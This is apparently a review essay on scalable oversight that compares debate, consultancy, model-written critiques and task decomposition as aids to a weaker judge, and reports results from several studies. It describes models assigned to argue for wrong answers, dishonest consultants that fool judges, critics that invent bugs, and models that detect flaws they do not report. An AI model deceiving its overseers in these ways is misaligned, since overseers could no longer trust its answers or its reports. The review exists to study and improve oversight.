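# Comparing critiques and task decomposition with debate and consultancy as aids to a weaker judge

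## The judge, the four kinds of help and the comparison that already exists

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that are too hard for the supervisor to check alone. It arises first in training. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This method is limited by the raters' judgement. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

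Researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to help a person decide on the answer to a question. One model can argue for an answer (consultancy), or two models can argue against each other (debate). A model can write down what is wrong with an answer (critique). The person can also split the question into smaller ones, have models answer those and combine the results (task decomposition). The judge is the person who decides, or the weaker model standing in for that person. A protocol is the set of fixed rules for who speaks, what the judge sees and what the judge must return at the end.

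An experiment on this problem needs questions that the judge cannot reliably answer but whose answers the researcher knows. In 2021, Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists, let the ordinary people work with the model, and mark the results against the specialists' answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with multiple-choice exam questions and a timed reading test. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided.

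Later studies simplified the design by replacing the specialists with an answer key, and many also replaced the human judge with a small language model, which is cheaper and faster. They created the gap between judge and helper in one of two ways. In the hidden-text setting, the helpers can read a source text and the judge cannot, so the judge sees only the arguments and any passages the helpers quote. In the other setting, the judge sees everything the helpers see but is a weaker model. This difference in setting explains much of the disagreement between the published results.

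### What happens under each protocol

Direct answering is the baseline. The judge reads the question and the possible answers and picks one without help. Where there is a source text, researchers often run direct answering both without the text and with it, to see how poorly the judge does alone and how well it could do with full information.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and after some rounds the judge decides whether to believe the consultant. In the original version, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. This is called an assigned stance; under an open stance, the model picks the side itself. They meant consultancy with an assigned stance as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which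 a capable model tries to win approval for something false. The danger is over-reliance, where the judge believes wrong help and does worse than it would have done alone.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate, the older idea, as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge names the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objections until neither agent can add to it, without knowing everything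 about either place. Most experiments use a simpler form, in which the researchers supply one right and one wrong answer and assign one to each debater.

To write a critique, a model reads a question and an answer and describes a flaw in the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A judge who missed this can check the story. The hope is that checking a flaw is easier than finding one, as it is with a bug in a program. Nobody replies to the critique or has to propose a different answer.

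In task decomposition, also called factored cognition, the judge splits the question into parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a human, H, who faces a question Q that is too big to answer directly. H puts a series of useful subquestions to copies of a model X and, after a fixed number of steps, combines the subanswers into an answer to Q. They write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the combination of the human and the model copies. In their full scheme, iterated amplification, X then learns to imitate the answers of this composite, which improves both X and the composite, and the cycle repeats. One of their examples is finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. No one person needs to hold the whole document in mind if each subquestion depends on only a small part of it.

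The four are related, and Irving and colleagues supply a piece of mathematics that brings out how. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge working alone can settle the questions that H(q) can compute, the class known as P. If a model may first supply an answer or a proof x for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. Now let a second model object with a statement y. The judge should accept only if some x survives every possible objection:

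∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

An answer followed by one critique has this form. Further rounds continue the alternation, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes optimal play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Even so, it gives a reason to expect a critique to give the judge some of the help a debate would.

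The same argument includes an example of decomposition, the problem of counting primes. One agent claims to know how many primes lie below x and how many of those lie below x/2. If the total is false, the count for one of the two halves must be false too. The opponent says which half, the first agent splits that half again, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. The debate breaks a huge task into parts, and only one part has to be examined at each step. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this from their own scheme, amplification, in which an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. In a debate, the answer comes from a debater trained to defend a position on the main question.

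### Debate against consultancy, 2023 and 2024

The established comparison is between debate, consultancy and direct answering. Michael and colleagues used hard reading questions from the QuALITY dataset about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long, and hid the stories from the judges. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% of the time after a human consultancy (p = 0.04). Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled their judges in 40% of sessions. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage.

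When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, the difference in judge accuracy vanished, with 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was less convincing when it defended the wrong answer, and judges were more accurate in those cases (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The result for human debaters also needs some caution, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added the consultancy condition only in June, and the set of participants changed in the meantime.

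Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, but with stronger models and more effort to make their arguments persuasive. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions and a second model selected the most persuasive. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, and both protocols had the same 900-word limit. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges answered 76%, 54% and 48% correctly, respectively.

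Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says that consultancy baselines like these can induce automation bias, an undue readiness to accept a machine's advice. Khan and colleagues consider the verified quotations essential, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it and the judge could not find out.

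In both studies an unaided judge is close to guessing, so almost any honest information about the story will help. A gain over direct answering in the hidden-text setting therefore combines two benefits, evidence that the judge lacked and better reasoning about that evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks with a hidden article, five were text tasks with nothing hidden (including mathematics, logic and general knowledge), and one used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of different strength judged.

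Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. Against direct answering the results were much less tidy. On the hidden-article tasks debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all four did best when they could simply read the article. Where nothing was hidden, the outcome on the text tasks depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did better alone than with a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
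- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse with a debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. They also found no significant difference between debate and direct answering on the image task.

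*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the three studies as showing that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. That is a fair summary except for the GPT-4 sessions of Michael and colleagues, but the finding may not tell us much. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, and in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the finding only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Direct answering is a harder test for debate, at least where the judge can see everything, and the evidence on that comparison up to 2024 is thin.

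### The two missing conditions

None of these studies gave the judge a critique, and none decomposed the question. Michael and colleagues tested debate and consultancy, each with human and with GPT-4 experts. Kenton and colleagues tested six protocols, all forms of direct answering, consultancy or debate. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model criticised some debaters' draft arguments and the debaters revised them, but the judge saw only the revised versions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wrote software meant to compare any oversight protocol with any other, and they name self-critique and iterated amplification among the candidates. Their trial, on 100 school mathematics problems, covered debate, consultancy, a single argument that the judge cannot question, and an unaided judge.

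In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September survey of the wider field, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) discuss debate alongside two other methods. In recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators take over parts of the human's judgement, in a hierarchy that ends with a person. Process reward models score each step of reasoning, not only the conclusion. Syed and colleagues think it "premature to rank these methods for production agents", because the good results for step-by-step scoring come mainly from mathematics and code, where one can check each step locally, and open-ended work often lacks labels for individual steps. They also call the evidence for debate primarily theoretical. That understates the evidence from the three experiments above, though none of them tested agents at work.

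Critique and decomposition are even harder to compare, because researchers first tested them on other tasks and with other measures. Saunders and colleagues tested critique by counting the flaws that people found in summaries. Christiano and colleagues tested decomposition by training models on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and comparing them with models trained on the correct answers. Neither result can be compared directly with the 88% and 78% of Khan and colleagues. What would it take to add critique and decomposition to the comparison, with the same judge, questions and score, and what have researchers learned from trying?

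There is some early evidence on critiques. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer model solved programming and logic problems, a critic model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. On macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit of the full debate.

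## How model-written critiques have been tested

Researchers tested critiques on human judges before they ran the debate experiments of 2023 and 2024. In these first tests, judges mainly had to find faults in an answer rather than pick the right one.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI worked with topic-based summarisation, in which the writer gets a passage, such as a short story or news article, and is asked to summarise one aspect of it, such as its setting. Contracted labelers wrote more than 6,000 such requests, with summaries, for over 2,000 passages. They also wrote critiques of model-written summaries, each describing one specific flaw. In addition, they marked whether summaries had any flaws and whether critiques were valid and helpful, and they rewrote summaries in response to critiques.

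The model learned by imitating these examples. The team first trained it on the human summaries and had labelers criticise the summaries it produced. They then trained a new model on all the data collected so far, had labelers judge its critiques, and trained again. The resulting model did every job in the chain, so the critic was exactly as capable as the writer. The team expected it to be able to detect the same mistakes in either role.

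In the main experiment, labelers received a request and a summary and had to write as many different critiques as they could think of. They could read the passage but were told to read only as much as they needed, so the experiment tests a judge who can see everything and is likely to skim. Some labelers worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques written by the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each was, and could click to copy one into their list and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing an honest job, or from a person trying to hide a serious flaw.

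Labelers who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more critiques than those working without help, and took about as long. On model-written summaries, they found flaws for 78% of inputs, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra critiques came directly from the model, and labelers edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. The largest increase was in minor flaws, mostly things the summary had left out, but the number of major and critical flaws also rose.

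None of this proves that the labelers judged better. A critic that always complains will lower ratings whether or not its complaints are sound, and this model had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect. One of the randomly chosen samples that Saunders and colleagues published shows the problem on a small scale. The summary had "principals" where it should have had "principles", and the model wrote five critiques of that one word. Two of them proposed wrong corrections, one to add an "l" and the other to add an "a".

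The deliberately misleading summaries allowed a better check, because their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, with a margin of about 5 points on each figure. The writers also judged which of the labelers' critiques were valid. The valid share hardly changed (73% alone, 71% with help), while valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Invalid critiques therefore rose too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

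Saunders and colleagues chose flaw-finding partly because they thought an effect would be easiest to measure there. They had first tried a task closer to judging, asking labelers to compare answers and treating the combined view of five unaided people as the truth. Human-written critiques made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only small improvements, within the noise. The team dropped the experiment because detecting an effect would have taken too much labelling. This result is in an appendix, but it deserves attention because later work on programming produced a similar one.

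### Whether a model can say what it can see

A critic can fail because it does not notice a flaw, or because it notices and cannot put the flaw into words that a person can check. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to tell these failures apart by comparing three abilities of the same model, which they call generation (G), discrimination (D) and critique (C). They convert each ability into the quality of the answer that comes out at the end, so that all three share a scale:

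- For G, the model writes one answer, and people rate it.
- For D, the model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The answer with the lower estimate goes forward.
- For C, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer that comes off better goes forward.

One way to score the result is the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against an ordinary answer from the same model. Without any selection this is 50%. With selection from N answers it can be at most 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for two. (Compare the chosen answer with one of the two at random. Half the time they are the same answer, which counts as half a win, and otherwise a perfect chooser always wins.)

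If selection by D works better than selection by C, the model can detect some bad answers without being able to convince a person of what is wrong with them. A judge who depends on critiques would then accept those answers, and training on the judge's decisions would reward them.

On the summaries this gap was positive and, discouragingly, stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to fault, but their critiques still fell short of their private estimates. Results were mixed on four artificial tasks with known answers. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, where the model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, and negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading questions.

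The measurement could be biased in either direction. Selection by critique has an advantage because a person, or a program for the artificial tasks, checks each critique, so the model can offer a complaint it has little confidence in and leave the checker to reject it. Selection by estimate may benefit from irrelevant clues. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler tends to make mistakes.

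Saunders and colleagues also ran a test related to debate, which they call two-step debate. A model answers a question, a model criticises the answer, and a human accepts the answer only if the critique is not helpful. The human therefore judges only the critique. No people took part in the test. The model's own estimate of helpfulness replaced the human's judgement, and the task was to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Accuracy rose as the model generated more critiques to choose from, but levelled off below the accuracy of asking the model directly whether the summary had a flaw. They warn that their helpfulness estimate may favour petty complaints over serious ones, and that larger models could change the result.

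### Bugs in programs

Two years later another OpenAI team applied the idea to computer code, where, unlike in summaries, people can agree on what counts as an error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reads a question and a program and returns comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. In their example, the program must open files only inside one directory and checks this by testing whether the file's path starts with the directory's name. CriticGPT returns a comment that a user could get round the check by giving another directory a name that starts the same way.

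Most of the training data came from a procedure called tampering. A contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also tested the bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. For each critique, they recorded whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and they rated its overall quality.

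The team then trained the critic with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used these ratings to train a reward model to predict how a contractor would rate a critique, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The known bug made the ratings more reliable, since contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained without tampered programs did much worse.

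The tests used two sets of programs. One had bugs that contractors had inserted, and the other had mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a rater had already caught in normal work. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but less like the errors models actually make.

The human reviewers used for comparison were contractors from the pool that helps train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the humans did, and raters who did not know the source preferred the models' critiques of those bugs more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring mistakes, CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over the humans' 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews,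 and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. They add that one could surely find people who would beat the models.

### The cost of invented flaws

A longer critique is more likely both to mention the real bug and to contain a false one. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real bugs. They compare this to the trade-off between recall (how many of the real bugs a critic reports) and precision (how many of the reported bugs are real).

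Reinforcement learning alone had made CriticGPT cautious. On the natural mistakes it could be less thorough than plain ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. To control the balance, the team made the model write 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

r + λn

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of code passages the critique comments on, and λ is a weight that the researchers set. A larger λ selects longer critiques. At the same level of invented problems, CriticGPT with this search was more thorough than ChatGPT, but its rate of invented bugs and nitpicks stayed well above that of the human reviewers. They describe the absolute rate as "still quite high".

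An example printed by McAleese and colleagues shows how invented bugs can affect a judge. A person wrote two functions to encrypt and decrypt text. CriticGPT complained that the code uses a library name that might clash with an outdated and insecure library, and that it ignores a tag meant to show whether anyone has altered the message. The paper reports that at least one of the comments on this program is an invented bug, but does not identify which. A reader who does not know cryptography, the kind of judge that critiques are meant to help, will find both complaints equally plausible.

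They also tested people and the critic together. Here contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which already stood in the form, and could keep, change, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The three conditions compare as follows:

- People alone missed the most problems and invented the fewest.
- The critic alone was far more thorough and invented the most.
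- The team was about as thorough as the critic and invented less than it did, though more than people alone.

The person therefore worked mainly as a filter, which counts against the worry that people will accept whatever the critic writes. But the team had no clear advantage over the critic in overall preference. Raters preferred the team's critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, and the critic's critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time, with overlapping intervals.

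Nobody knows how cautious or bold a critic should be. McAleese and colleagues say the right experiment would be to collect one set of training data with a cautious critic and another with a bold one, train a model on each, and compare the models, but they considered this too expensive. They instead assume that contractors who catch more bugs will give better training labels. They note that this assumption could be wrong if critics remove some human biases but add consistent new ones.

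A further test went beyond code, using answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless. CriticGPT critiqued these answers, and people reviewed the ones in which it claimed to have found a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and the reviewers saw its critiques when they decided.

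### When the judge had to choose the right program

The study's closest equivalent to a debate experiment is again in an appendix. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a model's critique of each program and had twenty minutes to say which was correct, without running the code. The results were "broadly negative". There was a small benefit in the data, but it was not statistically significant.

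The team attributes the failure to unequal effort. The model rarely solved the problems on which a person could not quickly tell the right program from the wrong one, so the team had to generate many attempts to get a correct program. The critic wrote only one critique per program and could not find the bugs that remained. The team used an early critic without the search step and expects the test to become informative as critics improve. A failure with a GPT-4-sized model in 2024 should not count as evidence about much stronger critics. It is still a reason not to read the main results as proof that critiques improve decisions, because the same pool of contractors took part in both experiments and benefited only in the one that counted bugs.

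The team also trained separate models to say only whether a program had been altered. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critic could often explain bugs that the yes-or-no model missed, whereas the model in the 2022 summarisation work seemed able to recognise bad answers that it could not explain. Whether models are better at recognising flaws or explaining them therefore depends on the task and probably on how each model was trained, so a judge cannot assume either way whether a critic knows of flaws it hasn't reported.

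### Tests since 2024

The human reviewers in these experiments disagreed a great deal about what makes a good critique, and reviewers in later work have disagreed too. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students gave their preferences among critiques of 200 responses, and any two of them agreed in 58.5% to 63% of cases. They agreed more often, in 73.5% to 79.5% of cases, when they compared the revised answers that came out of the critiques.

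One response is to evaluate critiques by their consequences instead of rating them directly. *RealCritic* (2025) is a benchmark in which a model must criticise an answer step by step and then correct it, and the correction determines the score. This removes both human taste and the judge from the measurement. A model that solves the problem again could therefore earn a good score for a critique that would not help a weaker reader. The benchmark measures the critic's ability but does not test whether a person can use the critique.

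*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reverses the roles, with people critiquing a model's descriptions of videos and the model using the critiques to write better descriptions. To find out which qualities of a critique matter, the researchers had language models damage good human critiques in one respect at a time: accuracy (no false information), completeness (every error mentioned) or constructiveness (an explanation of how to fix the error). This applies the 2024 tampering method to the critique instead of the answer. The method would also suit a judging experiment. Judges could be given critiques that contain a known false complaint, and the number who accept it would directly measure over-reliance.

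That measure is missing from most of the work on critique, and studies of other kinds of help suggest that it would matter. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) is a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw labels suggested by a model, without any critique, strongly tended to adopt them and felt more confident, but did not work faster. Models scored up to 0.56 higher on F1, which runs from 0 to 1, when judged against these assisted labels than against labels from unaided people. People who give more confident ratings with a model's help may therefore be agreeing with the model more without being more accurate. For the same reason, the lower ratings that Saunders and colleagues recorded do not show on their own that critiques made people more accurate.

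Both human studies in *Confirmation bias* support its conclusion that it is hard to give meaningful help to judges who can already see an AI system's output and know that the system is usually but not always right. Judges who receive critiques are nearly always in that position, because an answer has to exist before it can be critiqued.

The main change since 2022 has been in how critiques are scored. Researchers rely less on opinions about critiques and more often check the critiques against a known error or a later correction. Experiments that give people critiques and score whether their final decision was right are still rare, and in the most systematic one, people also judge critiques of critiques.

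### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the common observation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Since a critique also has to be produced, they propose that judging a critique should be easier than writing it, and that the same should hold for a critique of a critique. For example, a long mathematical proof may be hard to check from start to finish, but a review of the proof has already picked out the critical steps.

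The procedure has these steps:

1. Two people independently answer the question Q and explain their reasoning. Call the answers R₁ and R₂.
2. Two other people each read both answers and write a critique, which compares the answers, gives reasons and ends with the critic's own answer to Q.
3. A judge reads the question, the two answers and the two critiques, and gives a final answer with reasons. This is a second-order critique, or C².

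For a third-order critique, two people do step 3 and another judge reads everything written so far. The judge at each stage can reject everything and choose an answer nobody has proposed. These critiques are broader than those of Saunders and colleagues, which describe a single flaw and do not commit the critic to an answer.

Each round of critique puts more people to work on a question, so an improvement might only reflect the extra effort. Wen and colleagues count every answer and every critique as one unit of effort. A second-order critique then takes five units (two answers, two critiques and the final judgement), and a critique of order n takes 2n + 1. Fair comparisons for a second-order critique are therefore a majority vote over five independent answers or a vote over three critiques of the same two answers, which also takes five units. In the recorded times, a critique usually took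 about as long as an answer or somewhat less, which roughly supports counting them equally.

Thirty-two graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, with up to twenty minutes per question at each stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | One critique | One second-order critique | Vote over five answers | Vote over three critiques |
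|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11 | 58.13 | 60.94 | 55.80 | 60.78 |
| School mathematics | 66.29 | 82.50 | 90.62 | 81.81 | 86.61 |
| Chinese reading | 71.56 | 78.65 | 84.38 | 79.69 | 84.38 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.00 | 75.00 | 79.69 | 78.12 | 77.08 |
| Civil service exam | 69.69 | 84.38 | 85.94 | 83.59 | 84.90 |

Accuracy rose at every stage in every subject, and second-order critique was always more accurate than the vote over answers. The gain over that vote was largest in school mathematics, at 90.62% against 81.81%. Participants also became more confident, and in Chinese reading the second-order judges took about ten minutes per question, compared with eighteen for the people answering.

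The evidence that a second layer of critique adds something to the first is weaker. With 64 questions, one question is worth 1.56 percentage points. The advantage over the better of the two votes is four points in mathematics, nothing in Chinese reading, and at most about one question in the other three subjects. Wen and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A score of 58 out of 64 (90.62%) has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so even the mathematics result might be partly luck. However, a rule that follows the majority of the earlier answers and critiques would have reached 81.25% in mathematics, so the second-order judges were doing more than following the majority.

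Third-order critiques were tested in two subjects. Accuracy rose to 67.19% in English reading and 93.75% in mathematics, compared with 63.28% and 91.15% for the best voting baselines using equal effort.

These participants were about equally able, and all were trying to be right. The experiment therefore shows that reviewing in layers can organise a group's effort well, but it did not involve a weak judge and a strong helper.

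### When a model writes the critiques

Wen and colleagues used harder questions from mathematics and English exams, on which the models did better than the participants. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and critiques, and the participants gave only the final judgement. The table shows how often the participants were right when they answered alone and when they judged two answers, two critiques or two second-order critiques from the model.

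| Task and model | Alone | From two answers | From two critiques | From two second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 |
| English, 7B | 34.38 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 |
| English, 72B | 34.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 |

Most of the gain comes in the first step, when people see two answers from a model that is better at the task than they are. In three of the four settings, critiques raise accuracy further, and a further layer then lowers it. In the fourth, English with the larger model, critiques lower accuracy and the further layer raises it to the best score in the group. It is hard to see a steady trend in these results, and the claim that judging gets easier at every level rests mainly on the experiments without AI.

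Oversight adds nothing if a person becomes more accurate but is still less accurate than the model. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the participants' accuracy with the average accuracy of the model output they had just read. The participants were usually more accurate, by up to 8.59 points. In two cases they were less accurate, by 0.78 and 1.56 points, although Wen and colleagues describe the participants' advantage as consistent.

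The choice of questions also favours the method. Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because a critic has nothing to compare when the answers are uniform. But the questions a model always gets wrong are the dangerous ones for an overseer, because both answers would be false, quite possibly in the same way, and both critiques might be false too.

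The researchers tested the procedure with models in every role on five benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and averaged ten runs. In most cases, critiques at any level did no better than the first answers. Two models showed some progress on a subset of hard questions. For instance, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 31.69% on mathematics to 34.56%, 35.19% and 35.89% over the three levels of critique. But the researchers selected these questions for their low scores on the first answers, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

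They also sorted the critiques by whether the answers given to the critic were right. When one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, the Qwen model ended on the right answer 55.5% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, 42.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the Qwen model reached the right answer 1.1% of the time. These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may well do better, but in these tests the critic mostly followed the answers it was given. For an overseer, the case where both answers are wrong matters most.

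### Conditions that the critique studies lack

The three main studies measured different things. Saunders and colleagues mainly counted flaws and collected ratings, and their one attempt to measure human accuracy found no reliable benefit from model-written critiques. McAleese and colleagues mainly compared ratings of critiques and recorded whether each critique mentioned a known bug. Their one test of verdicts also failed to show a benefit. Wen and colleagues scored verdicts against an answer key, but their judges chose among several options rather than accepting or rejecting a single proposed answer. Finding more flaws does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate, since a judge who finds more flaws may also reject more good answers.

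None of the three papers tested debate or consultancy with a human judge. Saunders and colleagues state that they did not compare critiques with any other form of assistance, and a model was the judge in their simulated two-step debate. McAleese and colleagues tested neither debate nor consultancy, and they list as a limitation that one round of critique "may be substantially weaker" than these methods, in which the judge can ask for explanations.

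Wen and colleagues discuss debate and task decomposition only as related ideas. Their judge can reject both sides or accept what both agree on, which the judge of a debate cannot do. A chain of critiques also does not require an answer to every part of a problem, as decomposition does. Their baselines were people working alone and people voting, so their results cannot show whether either difference helps the judge.

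## How task decomposition has been tested

Task decomposition can split up the work of producing an answer or the work of checking an existing one. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) gives the example of listing all the nouns in a sentence, which is producing an answer, and deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better response to that request, which is checking. Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on factored cognition with human participants, switched from the first kind of task to the second in March 2019. It reasoned that if experts or AI systems can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding those answers from small pieces.

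Only the second use helps a judge in the way that debate or a critique does. The best-known experiments concern the first use, but they show what can go wrong when many workers each handle one piece.

### Splitting a task to produce an answer

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. In another, the model has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. Call the shuffle σ and suppose the question is where item x lands after 2k repetitions. The program that stood in for the human asks the model X where x lands after k repetitions, and then where that position leads after k more:

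σ<sup>2k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x))

An odd number of repetitions takes one extra step, which the program can look up. At first X answers at random, so the program can only answer questions that need no help from X, such as those with two or three repetitions. X learns to copy those answers, and the program can then use X to handle slightly longer sequences, and so on up to 63 repetitions.

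The researchers also trained a second model to imitate how the program chose subquestions and combined the replies. This took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, while the models trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, modestly more training steps than those models and about twice the computation per question.

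The result shows that a model can learn a task from instructions for splitting it, without seeing a correct answer to the full question. However, each task had a known method of splitting that always worked. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split realistic tasks.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied task decomposition to summarising whole novels, which takes people a long time to do or to check. A fixed program cuts the book into short passages, and a model based on GPT-3 summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until a single summary covers the book. For later passages, it also uses the earlier summaries as context. The team trained the model on example summaries written by labelers and on the labelers' choices between pairs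 of the model's summaries.

Splitting up the task of summarizing books also made the summaries easier to check, because labelers could judge a summary of half a novel by comparing it with a few pages of shorter summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times more without decomposition, because someone would have had to read the whole book.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The largest model did better when trained on labelers' choices than when trained only to imitate their summaries.

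These ratings measure the finished summaries. They do not show whether a labeler who has read only the lower-level summaries judges as well as one who has read the book, which is what matters for oversight.

Christiano and colleagues split tasks with a program and Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule, but Ought (2018) had people do the splitting. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each person saw one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer the question there or pass on subquestions. They solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

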